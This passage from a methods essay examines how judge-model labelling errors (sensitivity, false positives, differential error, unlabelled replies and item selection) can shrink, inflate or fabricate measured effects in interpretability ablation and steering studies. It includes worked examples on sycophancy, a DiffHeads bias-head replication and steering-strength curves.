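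A second model can serve as a sensitivity check, which tests how far the result depends on the choice of judge. Fang and colleagues ran one because GPT-4o had helped select their steering features and was also one of the three models that evaluated them. They removed GPT-4o and counted a success only when both remaining models agreed. The average success rate of their method fell from 76% to 72% on mathematics problems and from 87% to 82% on science questions. Ordinary steering vectors also fell by 3 to 4 points, so the ranking of the methods did not change. GPT-4o's preferences are therefore unlikely to have produced the ranking, but the three models could still share a mistake, such as a bias toward the passage marked "after".

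Davide and Collovà first used a language model as one of their two annotators and later replaced it with a person. Kappa for labeling outputs as corrected or not corrected was 0.76 with the model and 0.68 with two people. The higher kappa is only weak evidence that the model was the better annotator. On 25 outputs split about evenly between the two labels, a kappa of 0.76 means 22 agreements and 0.68 means 21, so if both figures come from the same 25 outputs, they differ by one agreement.

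Over 50 judgements, the model used only three of the five labels, while one person used four and the other used all five. Both rounds ended with 11 corrections in the false-name arm and none in the random arm, so the main result didn't depend on the model. But the model never chose "degraded", so its labels couldn't show that the ablation had made any answers worse. In the human round, the annotators found three such answers.

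## How much does label error change a measured causal effect?

An audit gives a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. For any true rate of a behaviour, we can use those two numbers to predict the rate measured from the judge's labels, and therefore how much its errors shrink, exaggerate or even create the measured effect of an intervention.

### The same errors in both arms

Let $p$ be the true share of an arm's replies that show the behaviour, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share $s$ of the cases and a share $f$ of the rest, so it reports a rate of

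$$q = sp + f(1-p) = f + Jp,$$

where $J = s - f$. This rate is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, place the crossover at $p = f/(f + 1 - s)$. For a judge that finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 30% of non-cases, that is 0.75.

Write $p_0$ and $q_0$ for the true and reported rates in the unaltered arm, and $p_1$ and $q_1$ for the rates under the intervention. If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, subtracting one from the other cancels $f$:

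$$q_1 - q_0 = J(p_1 - p_0).$$

Suppose ablating some heads lowers the true sycophancy rate from 0.60 to 0.30, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, so $J$ is 0.80. The measured rate will be 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.58 before the ablation and 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.34 after it, a fall of 24 points instead of 30.

This kind of error is fairly harmless. It can't produce an effect where there is none, or reverse one as long as $J$ is above 0. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that it multiplies the effects of all interventions by the same constant, so it also keeps them in the right order. A researcher with human labels to estimate $J$ can divide the measured effect by it to undo the shrinkage.

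Label error distorts relative changes more than differences. The ablation above removed half of the sycophancy, but the judge's labels show a cut of only 41%. The gap is much wider for rare behaviours, because false positives set a minimum for the reported rate. If an intervention reduced a behaviour from 5% to 1%, the same judge would report a fall from 14.0% to 10.8%, so a cut of four fifths would look like a cut of less than a quarter.

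### More replies for the same evidence

Label errors shrink the effect but leave the random variation in the reported rates about as large as before. The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so shrinking it by a factor of $J$ multiplies the sample by roughly $1/J^2$. For two independent arms, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

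$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[q_0(1-q_0) + q_1(1-q_1)\right]}{(q_1-q_0)^2}$$

replies per arm. The table applies this to the true fall from 0.60 to 0.30.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | $J$ | Measured fall | Replies per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 117 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 269 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1,086 |

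*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same $1/J^2$ factor for the test-set part of the variance when both arms use the same questions. When the behaviour is rare, the number of replies needed grows by more than this factor, because false positives also add variation. Detecting the fall from 5% to 1% takes about 280 replies per arm with perfect labels and about 1,660 with a $J$ of 0.80. That is about six times as many, whereas $1/J^2$ alone would give 1.6 times.

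A null result from a weak judge is therefore poor evidence that an intervention did nothing. With 100 replies per arm and a judge with a $J$ of 0.40, a study would miss this 30-point effect about 60% of the time.

### Different errors in each arm

An intervention changes the text that the judge reads, so the judge's error rates may change with it. With separate values for each arm, the measured effect is $(f_1 + J_1p_1) - (f_0 + J_0p_0)$. Adding and subtracting $J_0p_1$ gives

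$$q_1 - q_0 = J_0(p_1-p_0) + (J_1-J_0)\,p_1 + (f_1-f_0).$$

The first term is the true effect, shrunk as before. The other two terms come entirely from the judge, and they remain even when the intervention doesn't change the behaviour.

An ablation could leave the true rate of sycophancy at 0.60 but make the model give in more subtly, so the judge misses more cases.

| | Unaltered model | After ablation |
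|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $J$ | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Reported rate | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Agreement with gold labels | 95% | 83% |

The apparent 12-point fall in sycophancy is spurious. An audit that pooled equal numbers of replies from both arms would find 89% agreement, which seems acceptable and would not reveal the problem. Collecting more replies makes the false effect look more statistically significant. It is 3.8 standard errors from zero with 500 replies per arm and 7.7 with 2,000.

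Much smaller shifts in a judge's error rates can reverse a small effect. In Schultzberg's worked example, a change to a product raises the share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on the old outputs and 0.87 on the new ones, with a specificity of 0.95 on both. The measured share of good outputs therefore falls by 0.25 points. Fiedler found a reversal in practice on biology questions, where two judges scored one model about 12 points behind when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

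The last two terms of the decomposition equal $\Delta s\,p_1 + \Delta f\,(1-p_1)$, where $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$ are the changes in sensitivity and false-positive rate. This is a weighted average of the two changes, so it can't exceed the larger of them. A measured effect of 30 points therefore has the right sign unless one of the judge's error rates moved by at least 30 points.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate how many errors a judge would have to make to produce a published effect on its own. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced five heads' outputs, the measured misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. If their judge labelled the original replies perfectly and never flagged a harmless one, it would have to miss 41% of the misaligned replies from the altered medical model to produce the whole fall, and 73% of those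 from the altered sports model. A 73% miss rate is hard to believe. A 41% miss rate is also unlikely, but only human labels of the altered model's replies could rule it out, and half that miss rate would still account for more than a third of the measured fall in the medical model.

Error can differ between arms even if no part of the grading has become less accurate. Some pipelines label clear replies with a rule and send ambiguous ones to a language model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the net error in an arm is then the average of the two routes' errors, weighted by the share of replies each handles. Suppose the rule's mistakes cancel out and the language model overcounts by 10 points. If an ablation makes replies vaguer and the language model's share rises from 20% to 60%, that shift raises the reported rate by 4 points.

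### Replies that get no label

Interventions often produce replies that the judge can't classify, and a researcher has to decide whether to keep these in the denominator. Let $c$ be the share of all replies that the judge labels as cases and $u$ the share it can't label. Counting the unlabelled replies as non-cases gives a rate of $c$, and dropping them gives $c/(1-u)$.

Suppose a model is sycophantic in 40% of its replies, and an ablation turns a quarter of all its replies into gibberish without changing the rest. The reported sycophancy rate then depends on the rule for scoring gibberish and on which replies became gibberish.

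| Replies that became gibberish | Kept as non-cases | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A random quarter | 30% | 40% |
| Only ones that would have been sycophantic | 15% | 20% |
| Only ones that would not have been | 40% | 53% |

Dropping the unlabelled replies is right if the breakage is random, but often it won't be, because the prompts that put the model under pressure may be the ones that break an ablated model. A cautious researcher can report the range from $c$, where none of the unlabelled replies would have been cases, to $c + u$, where all of them would. In the first row, that range is 30% to 55%, which is wide enough to hide most effects of ordinary size.

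Retries can hide how often an ablation makes a model's output unreadable. Fiedler collected five answers per question from each model, used the first one in a readable format, and dropped 61 of 1,351 mathematics questions for which neither model had produced any. This is sensible for comparing two intact models. In an ablation study, though, a model that wrote unreadable text 60% of the time would still supply a usable answer to 92% of the questions if its attempts were independent. Crayton recommends publishing the number of missing labels for each arm, and studies should also report the number of failed attempts.

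### Items that the judge let in

Many measures apply only to some items, and a judge often decides which. For instance, the sycophancy rate used by Genadi and colleagues leaves out questions where the judge marks the model's answer wrong before any pressure. If the judge mistakenly marks a wrong first answer as correct, a wrong second answer can look like capitulation.

Suppose a model never changes its answer under pressure and answers 520 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge marks 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong answers as correct, with independent errors each time. If the experiment keeps only questions whose answers the judge first marks as correct, it keeps 494 that the model answered correctly and 48 that it answered wrongly. When the judge grades the same answers again after the pressure, it marks about 25 of the 494 and 43 of the 48 as incorrect. The experiment counts these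 68 label changes as capitulations, so it measures a sycophancy rate of 12.5% (68 of 542) when the true rate is zero.

Now suppose an ablation damages the model's knowledge, so that it answers only 400 questions correctly but still never gives in. The judge's error rates are unchanged, so it admits 380 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. Of those 440, 73 seem to flip, or 16.6%, and sycophancy appears to have risen by four points. Equal error rates in both arms were enough to prevent a spurious effect in a simple count, but not when the judge also decides which answers are included. The example overstates the problem if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes when the second answer resembles the first.

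Even with a perfect judge, a measured effect can be misleading if each arm selects its own items. Suppose a model gives in to pressure on 10% of the 500 questions it knows well and 50% of the 500 it barely knows, for an overall rate of 30%. If an ablation makes it fail 300 of the barely known questions at the first step, those questions drop out of the sample and the rate falls to 21%, even though the model is no better at resisting pressure on any question. Choosing the items in advance and using the same ones in every arm prevents this.

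Choosing the test prompts by the behaviour itself can also make an ablation that does nothing appear to work. A researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy may run the unaltered model, keep the prompts on which the judge flagged the reply, and test the ablation on those. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts produce real sycophancy and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. It flags 180 real cases and 80 false ones. If the ablation does nothing and the judge labels a fresh set of replies with new errors, it will flag 162 of the 180 and 8 of the 80. The measured rate on the selected prompts falls from 100% to 65%, although the model's behaviour has not changed. A control arm on the same prompts shows how much of a fall is due to selection. Davide and Collovà's random-direction arm was such a control.

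Two judges can also disagree widely about which items fit a label. *RAW* (2026) estimates the effects of refusals in conversations with deployed models, using a language model to identify the refusals. In one group of GPT-4o-mini conversations, this judge found 978 refusals. WildGuard, a separate classifier, found 339 and labelled 82% of the first judge's refusals as compliance. The estimated effect was null with either set of labels, although the two sets largely marked different conversations as refusals.

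Checking only the items a judge admits can't reveal what it left out. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied job adverts that a language model had sorted into remote and non-remote. The adverts it labelled remote passed a check of precision, the share of them that really were remote. But the model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, and the measured pay gap came out nearly 40% too small. A similar problem would arise in a sycophancy study if the judge admitted only questions with tersely worded answers and the model defended those answers more firmly than others.

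### Prompts that seem to change sides

Researchers usually give both arms the same prompts, so they can count how many replies switched from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and how many switched back. Judge errors inflate both counts. Suppose an intervention changes nothing and the judge's errors on the two sets of replies are independent. A prompt with two sycophantic replies will then appear to switch with probability $2s(1-s)$, and a prompt with two non-sycophantic replies with probability $2f(1-f)$. If the judge's sensitivity $s$ is 0.90 and its false-positive rate $f$ is 0.10, both probabilities equal 0.18. On average, 72 of 400 prompts would seem to switch, half in each direction.

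The false switches cancel in the difference between arms, but not in the separate counts of cured and harmed prompts. In the earlier example, where the ablation lowers sycophancy from 0.60 to 0.30, suppose we assume that it cures 30% of prompts and harms none.

| Change between arms | True share of prompts | Share the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic to not sycophantic | 30.0% | 30.6% |
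| Not sycophantic to sycophantic | 0% | 6.6% |
| Net fall | 30.0 points | 24.0 points |

A reader of the middle row could easily conclude that the ablation makes the model worse on some prompts, and go looking for the mechanism. The count of cured prompts looks almost exactly right, but only because opposite errors happen to cancel.

The extra switches also reduce the advantage of pairing. With perfect labels, detecting this effect takes 19 prompts in a paired design, or 40 replies per arm with independent samples. With the imperfect judge, it takes 43 prompts or 64 replies per arm. The judge's errors multiply the number of prompts a paired design needs by 2.3, more than the 1.6 that $1/J^2$ would suggest. A deterministic judge gives the same label twice to any reply that the intervention leaves unchanged word for word, so the actual increase depends on how many replies change.

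A small paired effect can depend on a few labels. Crayton asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then followed up with either a neutral request to reconsider or a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. On 300 matched pairs, an automatic scorer found unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after the confident message. With a language model as the reference rater, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. That difference amounts to seven pairs, so changing seven of the 600 labels would erase it. A second reference model disagreed with the first on 4.75% of all labels, or about 28 in 600. Both reference models gave the same 2.3-point difference, but they could share an error because neither is human.

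A researcher can do the same calculation for any paired result by multiplying the net difference by the number of pairs. If the answer is smaller than the number of labels the judge probably got wrong, the result depends on those errors cancelling.

### Annotation errors across 2,361 hypotheses

The algebra shows what label errors could do but not how often they change a conclusion. The largest test comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 annotation tasks from published studies, such as identifying a tweet's stance or a manifesto's economic position. They had 18 language models label the texts using several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

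The researchers then formed 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones? They tested every hypothesis with the regression

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = \alpha + \beta x,$$

where $y$ is the label and $x$ marks the group. This is the same comparison as a two-arm experiment with a yes-or-no outcome. They ran it once with the reference labels, mostly from human annotators, and again with each set of model labels, and checked whether the two runs agreed on statistical significance and direction.

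| Source of labels | Found a difference when the reference showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk averages the first column with the sum of the next two. The last row is the most informative for judging experiments. Random labels carry no information, so they miss nearly every real difference, but they seldom produce a false one because their errors are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced false differences three times as often. Some of these were borderline cases, as the rate of false differences approached 70% where the reference result was close to significance. The rest suggest that GPT-4o's errors differed between the groups,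 which is the differential error in the decomposition above.

Higher label accuracy only partly reduced the risk of wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated effect size was still off by 40% on average.

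Researchers could often get the answer they wanted by choosing the annotator. For 94% of the hypotheses with no reference difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still true for 70%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that switching annotators matters because each model has its own pattern of errors and so biases the estimate differently. An interpretability researcher can get a misleading result the same way, by trying several judges and reporting the one that gives the clearest ablation effect.

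The error rates don't apply directly to interpretability experiments. Baumann and colleagues compared groups of existing texts, and about half of the groupings depended on whether a text contained some keyword. A word like "economy" can affect the annotator's labels as well as define the group, so the error rate can differ between groups. An ablation experiment uses the same prompts in both arms, so the prompts' topics can't cause such a difference. The intervention can still change the length, tone and coherence of the replies, and any of these may affect the judge's labels.

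Effects in interpretability are also often large. For example, sycophancy rose 53 points when Pandey zeroed thirteen heads. In the social-science data, the risk fell as effects grew. Those datasets often contained thousands of texts, enough to make a slight bias statistically significant, while many ablation studies have a few hundred replies and are more likely to miss real effects. The social-science annotators were models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models made fewer errors, though with diminishing returns.

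Other differences suggest that the risk is higher in interpretability studies. Baumann and colleagues discarded texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which removed many of the hardest ones. An interpretability study has to label every reply, including the strange ones that altered models write. The models that labelled texts in the social-science study also weren't grading their own writing, and no intervention was active inside them as they worked.

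## Does a judge that passed its check still work on the outputs of an altered model?

A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary replies but make different mistakes on an altered model's replies, and those mistakes can look like an effect of the intervention. Only human labels on the altered replies can reveal this, and few interpretability studies collect them. Alam collected them in an audit of a method that tries to remove social bias by switching off attention heads. The audit also covers how the method uses labels to choose which heads to switch off.

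### Choosing heads by the label on the answer

The method, DiffHeads, builds on a difference between two prompting styles. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked eight language models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models often named one group when told to answer directly, but more often gave a fair answer when told to think step by step. The average unfairness score was 51.8 for direct answers and 9.4 for step-by-step ones, and every model showed the gap.

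Han and colleagues proposed that a few heads in the last layer produce stereotyped answers and stay largely inactive while the model reasons. To find such heads, they put every question to the model in both styles and had an automatic detector label each answer fair or unfair. They then scored each head separately on the fair and the unfair answers. In Alam's notation, slightly simplified, a head's score on one answer is

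$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[(W_h z_{r,h})^{\top}\bar v\right]_+^2.$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $z_{r,h}$ is the head's output at token $r$, and $W_h$ is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream. The reference direction $\bar v$ comes from the first few tokens of the answer, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. A head with values of 3 and −1 along $\bar v$ at two tokens scores (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5. The "bias heads" are those in the top $k$ on unfair answers but not on fair ones, and the method sets their output to zero while the model generates text.

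Han and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence for the method. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, masking the heads tied to unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 with direct answers and 60 with step-by-step ones, while masking the heads tied to fair answers changed it by at most 2 and 7. These are absolute changes, which don't distinguish a rise from a fall, and Han and colleagues describe them as rises. The test therefore shows that the heads influence the answers, but not that masking them makes the answers fairer. The evidence for fairness comes from the full method, which they report cut unfairness by 49.4% with direct answers and 40.3% with step-by-step ones, without harming the models' usefulness.

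Alam repeated the procedure at a smaller scale on the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 60 questions to find the heads and 80 new ones, covering eight pairs of social groups, to test them. Both models again gave unfair answers more often when answering directly than when reasoning (80% versus 23% for Qwen, and 78% versus 17% for Llama). But masking the bias heads did not reduce unfairness in any arm that Alam accepted as valid.

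### A labeller that had already passed

Alam labeled answers with hand-written rules instead of a language-model judge. The rules apply to the first 250 characters of an answer. An answer counts as unfair if it opens with a group's name or names exactly one group without hedging, fair if it declines or hedges, and unclassifiable otherwise.

An early version of these rules matched the human label on 95 of 100 Qwen answers, on all 100 after being adjusted to fit them, and on 27 of 30 Llama answers held back for testing. But none of these answers came from the files behind the final results, and the Llama answers all came from the unaltered model. A later search through 3,932 stored responses found 59 that the rules mishandled. In 15 of them, the rule for opening words ignored a negation. For example, it labeled "Rich people are not inherently more intelligent than poor people" unfair because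 the sentence begins with a group. The earlier checks had found no errors of this kind.

After adding rules for these cases, Alam labelled 120 answers blind, drawn from 26 strata, one for each of the experiment's 13 arms on each of the two models. The arms were the unaltered model, the model without its bias heads, the model without a contrasting set of heads, and ten versions with random heads masked.

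| Labeller's verdict | Human: unfair | Human: fair | Human: unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| Fair | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| Unclassifiable | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The labeller agreed with the human on 104 of the 120 answers (86.7%), and the earlier version agreed on 84.2%. A labeller that always answered "unfair" would have agreed on 76%. Corrected for chance, the labeller's agreement with the human was a kappa of 0.68. It called 3 of the 25 fair answers unfair and 4 of the 91 unfair answers fair.

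Alam found no detectable difference in agreement between types of arm, but the sample was so small that it could hardly have shown one. Ninety of the 120 answers came from the random arms, where agreement was 83%. The published rates imply only one disagreement among the other 30 answers, which were spread across the unaltered model, the masked bias heads and the contrasting heads on both models. With about ten answers for each of these types of arm, a large drop in accuracy could have gone undetected. Even agreement on ten out of ten answers gives a 95% interval that starts at 72%.

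### Longer answers and a fixed window

The labeller agreed with the human on 88 of the 97 audited answers that fit within its 250-character limit (90.7%) and on 16 of the 23 longer ones (69.6%). The second percentage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 84%.

Masking the bias heads more than doubled the average answer length, from 21 to 47 tokens on Qwen and from 27 to 60 on Llama. The share of answers that ran past the window rose from 14% to 48% on Qwen and from 18% to 44% on Llama. If agreement depends only on length, we would expect masking to lower it from 88% to 81% on Qwen, even though the rules stayed the same.

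In an appendix, Alam estimated how much this could have distorted the result by recomputing the change in unfairness under several models of the labeller's errors. Alam took its sensitivity and specificity on long answers from the audit and assumed they were the same in every arm.

| Model | Reported change in unfairness | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +1.3 points | +1.3 to +8.7 points |
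| Llama | +8.6 points | +8.6 to +16.1 points |

The correction makes the method look worse. Suppose 80% of answers are unfair both with and without masking, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 on short answers, but 0.75 and 0.25 on long ones. It would label 78% of short answers and 65% of long ones unfair. With Qwen's mix of lengths, the reported rate would fall from 76.2% for the unaltered model to 71.8% after masking, even though behaviour had not changed. Since the actual labels showed a slight rise, the true rise was probably larger.

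Alam attributes the direction of the correction to lower sensitivity and specificity on long answers. The direction also depends on how common unfair answers are. If only 20% were unfair, the same errors would raise the reported rate on long answers from 27% to 35%. The size of the correction is very uncertain because the sensitivity and the specificity each come from eight long answers. An estimate of 6 out of 8, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.93.

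These error rates don't transfer to language-model judges, which can process a whole answer and don't depend on particular phrases. But cut-offs are common in those pipelines too. Bodin and colleagues, for instance, stop generation at 256 tokens, so their judge has to grade truncated replies without their endings. More generally, an intervention can make a model produce more of whatever kind of text the judge handles badly, whether long, vague or repetitive.

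### Broken text that counts as fair

An ablation that damages a model's writing can stop the model from naming groups without making it less biased. Alam first saw this with an earlier set of 100 questions, on which the unaltered Qwen gave 98 unfair answers. With one random set of heads masked, Qwen gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that the labeller couldn't classify. An early version of the analysis kept those 18 in the denominator, which made the rate of unfair answers appear to fall from 98% to 80%. With them excluded, the rate is 97.6%.

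Of the 19 answers that no longer counted as unfair, 14 were degenerate, compared with 20 of the other 81. Most of the damage was slight, such as the doubled word in "People from the the north". The screen that caught this damage checks for doubled words, lines repeated three or more times, low word variety, copying of the prompt, and recurring four-word sequences. It has to run before any rule that assigns a label, because a corrupted answer may still contain a phrase that counts as a refusal.

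Dropping unclassifiable answers did not prevent a second false success. The instructions for DiffHeads leave the reference direction partly undefined, so Alam tried two interpretations, which selected mostly different heads. Masking one of these sets of heads in Llama left 25 of 80 answers (31%) unclassifiable. Among the rest, the unfairness rate was 58.2%, compared with 70.8% for the unaltered model. This was the only fall in any bias-head arm, at 12.7 points. Alam excluded the arm because more than 20% of its output was unclassifiable, and attributes the fall to the model breaking.

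That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The published figures imply that 32 of the 80 answers were unfair and 23 were fair, with 25 missing. If none of the missing answers was unfair, the rate would be 40%, and if all were, it would be 71%, almost exactly the unaltered model's rate. Masking these heads also changed the model's next-token probabilities more than any other arm did. However, the screen for degenerate text flagged only one of the 80 answers, though it misses corruption at the level of typos. In the blind audit, the human could classify eight of the eleven answers that the labeller couldn't, so some of the missing 25 were probably readable. The audit doesn't seem to have included this additional arm, because its 26 strata match the 13 main arms on each model. Reading the 25 answers would have shown how many were broken.

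### What the label selected

Alam had used the same labels to choose which heads to mask. To test what the head scores measure, Alam made a second ranking from the same scores, splitting the answers by length instead of by fairness. The two rankings were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.95 on Qwen and −0.77 on Llama. An obvious explanation is that the bias heads are simply heads that are active in short answers, since naming a group takes a few words and declining to choose takes a sentence or more. Further checks on the same data supported this explanation, and Alam predicted that an experiment would confirm it.

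In the experiment, the ten heads stayed fixed and Qwen answered the same 60 questions under four prompts. Two were the original direct and step-by-step prompts. Of the two new prompts, one asked for a choice and a detailed explanation, and the other asked for one short sentence. The new prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked.

| Prompt | Answers with a label | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with "unfair" |
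|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Across all four prompts, the score still correlated with length at −0.76. Within individual prompts, its correlation with length ranged from strongly negative to positive, while its correlation with the label was always positive. The one-sentence answers were the most informative because they averaged ten tokens and varied little in length. A score that tracked only length should have varied little across them too, but the score still separated unfair answers from fair ones.

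Ruling out length doesn't show that the heads carry bias, because the label also overlaps with other things, including the prompt. Which of the four prompts a response came from explained 64% of the variation in the score, more than length and label did together (52%). In the original design, splitting answers by label comes close to splitting them by prompt. Of the 57 unfair Qwen answers in Alam's data, 48 came from the direct prompt, while 31 of the 43 fair ones came from the step-by-step prompt. Using every question in both styles keeps the questions matched, and Han and colleagues argue that this rules out differences in content between the two sets, but the fair and unfair answers still come largely from different prompts.

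The label also overlaps with whether an answer names a social group. In the one-sentence condition, the two matched on 59 of 60 answers, partly because the rules label an answer unfair only if they detect a group's name. The rest of the overlap comes from how the model declines. Its short refusals tend to use wording like "not determined by gender", so 12 of the 13 fair answers named no group. The data therefore can't distinguish heads that carry a stereotype from heads that help write the word "men". With a language-model judge, the overlap wouldn't follow from the rules, but it would probably remain large, because an answer that picks a group usually has to name it.

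### Choosing and scoring with one instrument

Suppose a labeller marks an answer as unfair whenever it names one group. A method that selects heads by this label will find heads that help write group names. Masking them makes the model write vaguer answers, which the same labeller marks as fair. The experiment then appears to succeed even if the model's associations about men and women haven't changed. Testing on new questions doesn't help, because the labeller makes the same mistake on them.

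Alam calls this construct circularity, to distinguish it from testing on the data used for selection. Yi Yang and colleagues noticed a version of it in 2023, when they ranked heads by their effect on a bias metric, so they tested the ablation with a second, independent metric. Later methods in this line of work dropped that precaution. DiffHeads has another circularity in its formula for the head score. The reference direction comes from the answer's own tokens, so the formula scores each head against a target that the head helped produce.

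Using a second judge for the final scoring would remove some of the problem, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Changing how the answers are produced would remove more. Alam suggests using the same prompt for fair and unfair answers, or comparing the probabilities of fixed candidate answers, so the model can't change their length or style.

### Random heads and a control that should have an effect

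Masking any ten heads may change a model's answers, so a study needs a comparison with random heads. For each model, Alam made ten random sets by replacing every bias head with another head from the same layer. The unfairness rates below exclude the sets that left too much output unclassifiable.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Bias heads masked (main arm) | 77.5% | 79.5% |
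| Random heads masked | 64.1% to 100% (9 sets) | 60.3% to 88.6% (8 sets) |

A study with only one random set could have concluded that masking the bias heads on Qwen raises unfairness by 13 points or lowers it by more than 22, depending on whether it used the lowest or the highest random set. One random set eliminated all 19 of Qwen's refusals, while two others raised the number to 27 of the 80 answers.

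Even ten sets make a weak significance test. If $k$ of $N$ random sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen heads, the usual one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

With ten random sets of heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. The random sets also need to match the chosen heads by layer. For this reason, Alam did not compare the Qwen heads with the existing random range when the second interpretation of the reference direction selected heads from earlier layers.

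A failure to find an effect is more convincing if the same experiment can find one elsewhere. Alam's control was the complement set, the heads that rank high on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Masking it changed 8 Qwen answers and 13 Llama answers from fair to unfair, and none the other way. Repeating the selection with the other reference direction gave largely different heads but similar results: 8 Qwen answers and 16 Llama answers changed from fair to unfair, and one changed the other way. So the 80 questions and the labeller could detect a loss of refusals.

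The control is less convincing as evidence that these particular heads matter. Three of the nine usable random sets on Qwen also changed answers only from fair to unfair, and two of them changed more answers than the complement set. The complement set's unfairness rate was inside the random sets' range on Qwen and outside it only on Llama. In one of the two Qwen selections, the bias heads themselves changed 8 answers from fair to unfair and none back, like the complement set. Alam takes this as a sign that both sets of heads contribute to refusing, in which case the labels did not separate bias from fairness.

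Alam acknowledges several limits of the replication. It used 60 questions to find the heads, where the original used 2,516, and both models ran in a compressed 4-bit form. The original doesn't specify the reference direction or the number of heads, so another interpretation might have worked. One author did all the human labelling. Roughly a third of the step-by-step answers got no label, because the model hadn't given a verdict within the first 250 characters or the rules couldn't find one. The results are good evidence that this kind of labelling can't show where bias is located, and weaker evidence that the original version of DiffHeads doesn't work.

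### When sad words count as evil

Language-model judges can also become less accurate as an intervention gets stronger. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered models toward twelve concepts, such as joy, depression and evil. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion contained the concept. Their theory predicts that the share of positive labels should rise along a smooth S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger.

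For a small Gemma model steered toward "evil", the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. The researchers found that the completions behind the early rise contained words only loosely related to evil, such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted. This was partly because the judge's prompt allowed a positive label for any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A broken completion could therefore count as a success, much as broken text counted as fair in the bias study.

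The theory probably explains why the false positives clustered at moderate strengths. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, most words become more likely as steering increases, then less likely, and words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it. Steering toward evil might therefore make gloomy words common at strengths where cruel ones are still rare. The judge's false-positive rate would then rise and fall as steering increases, so a single audit figure could not describe it.

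A stricter prompt substantially reduced the early spike. It told the judge to accept only text whose main meaning was malicious harm or cruelty. It also gave examples of both labels, including a string of words about sorrow, tears and cold as a negative example. Taimeskhanov and colleagues doubt that replacing yes-or-no labels with a continuous score would solve the problem, because the same judge might still give loosely related words a substantial score.

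The researchers noticed the error because the curve had the wrong shape. If the false positives had made it rise smoothly, the researchers might have taken it as support for the theory. Comparing several judges did not expose the problem, since the instruction-tuned ones all produced similar S-shaped curves. The method is also somewhat circular, because Gemma 3 12B both labeled the outputs and wrote the example texts that defined each steering direction. If it treats sadness as part of evil, both the direction and the labels may reflect that.

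### Comparing one automatic scorer with another

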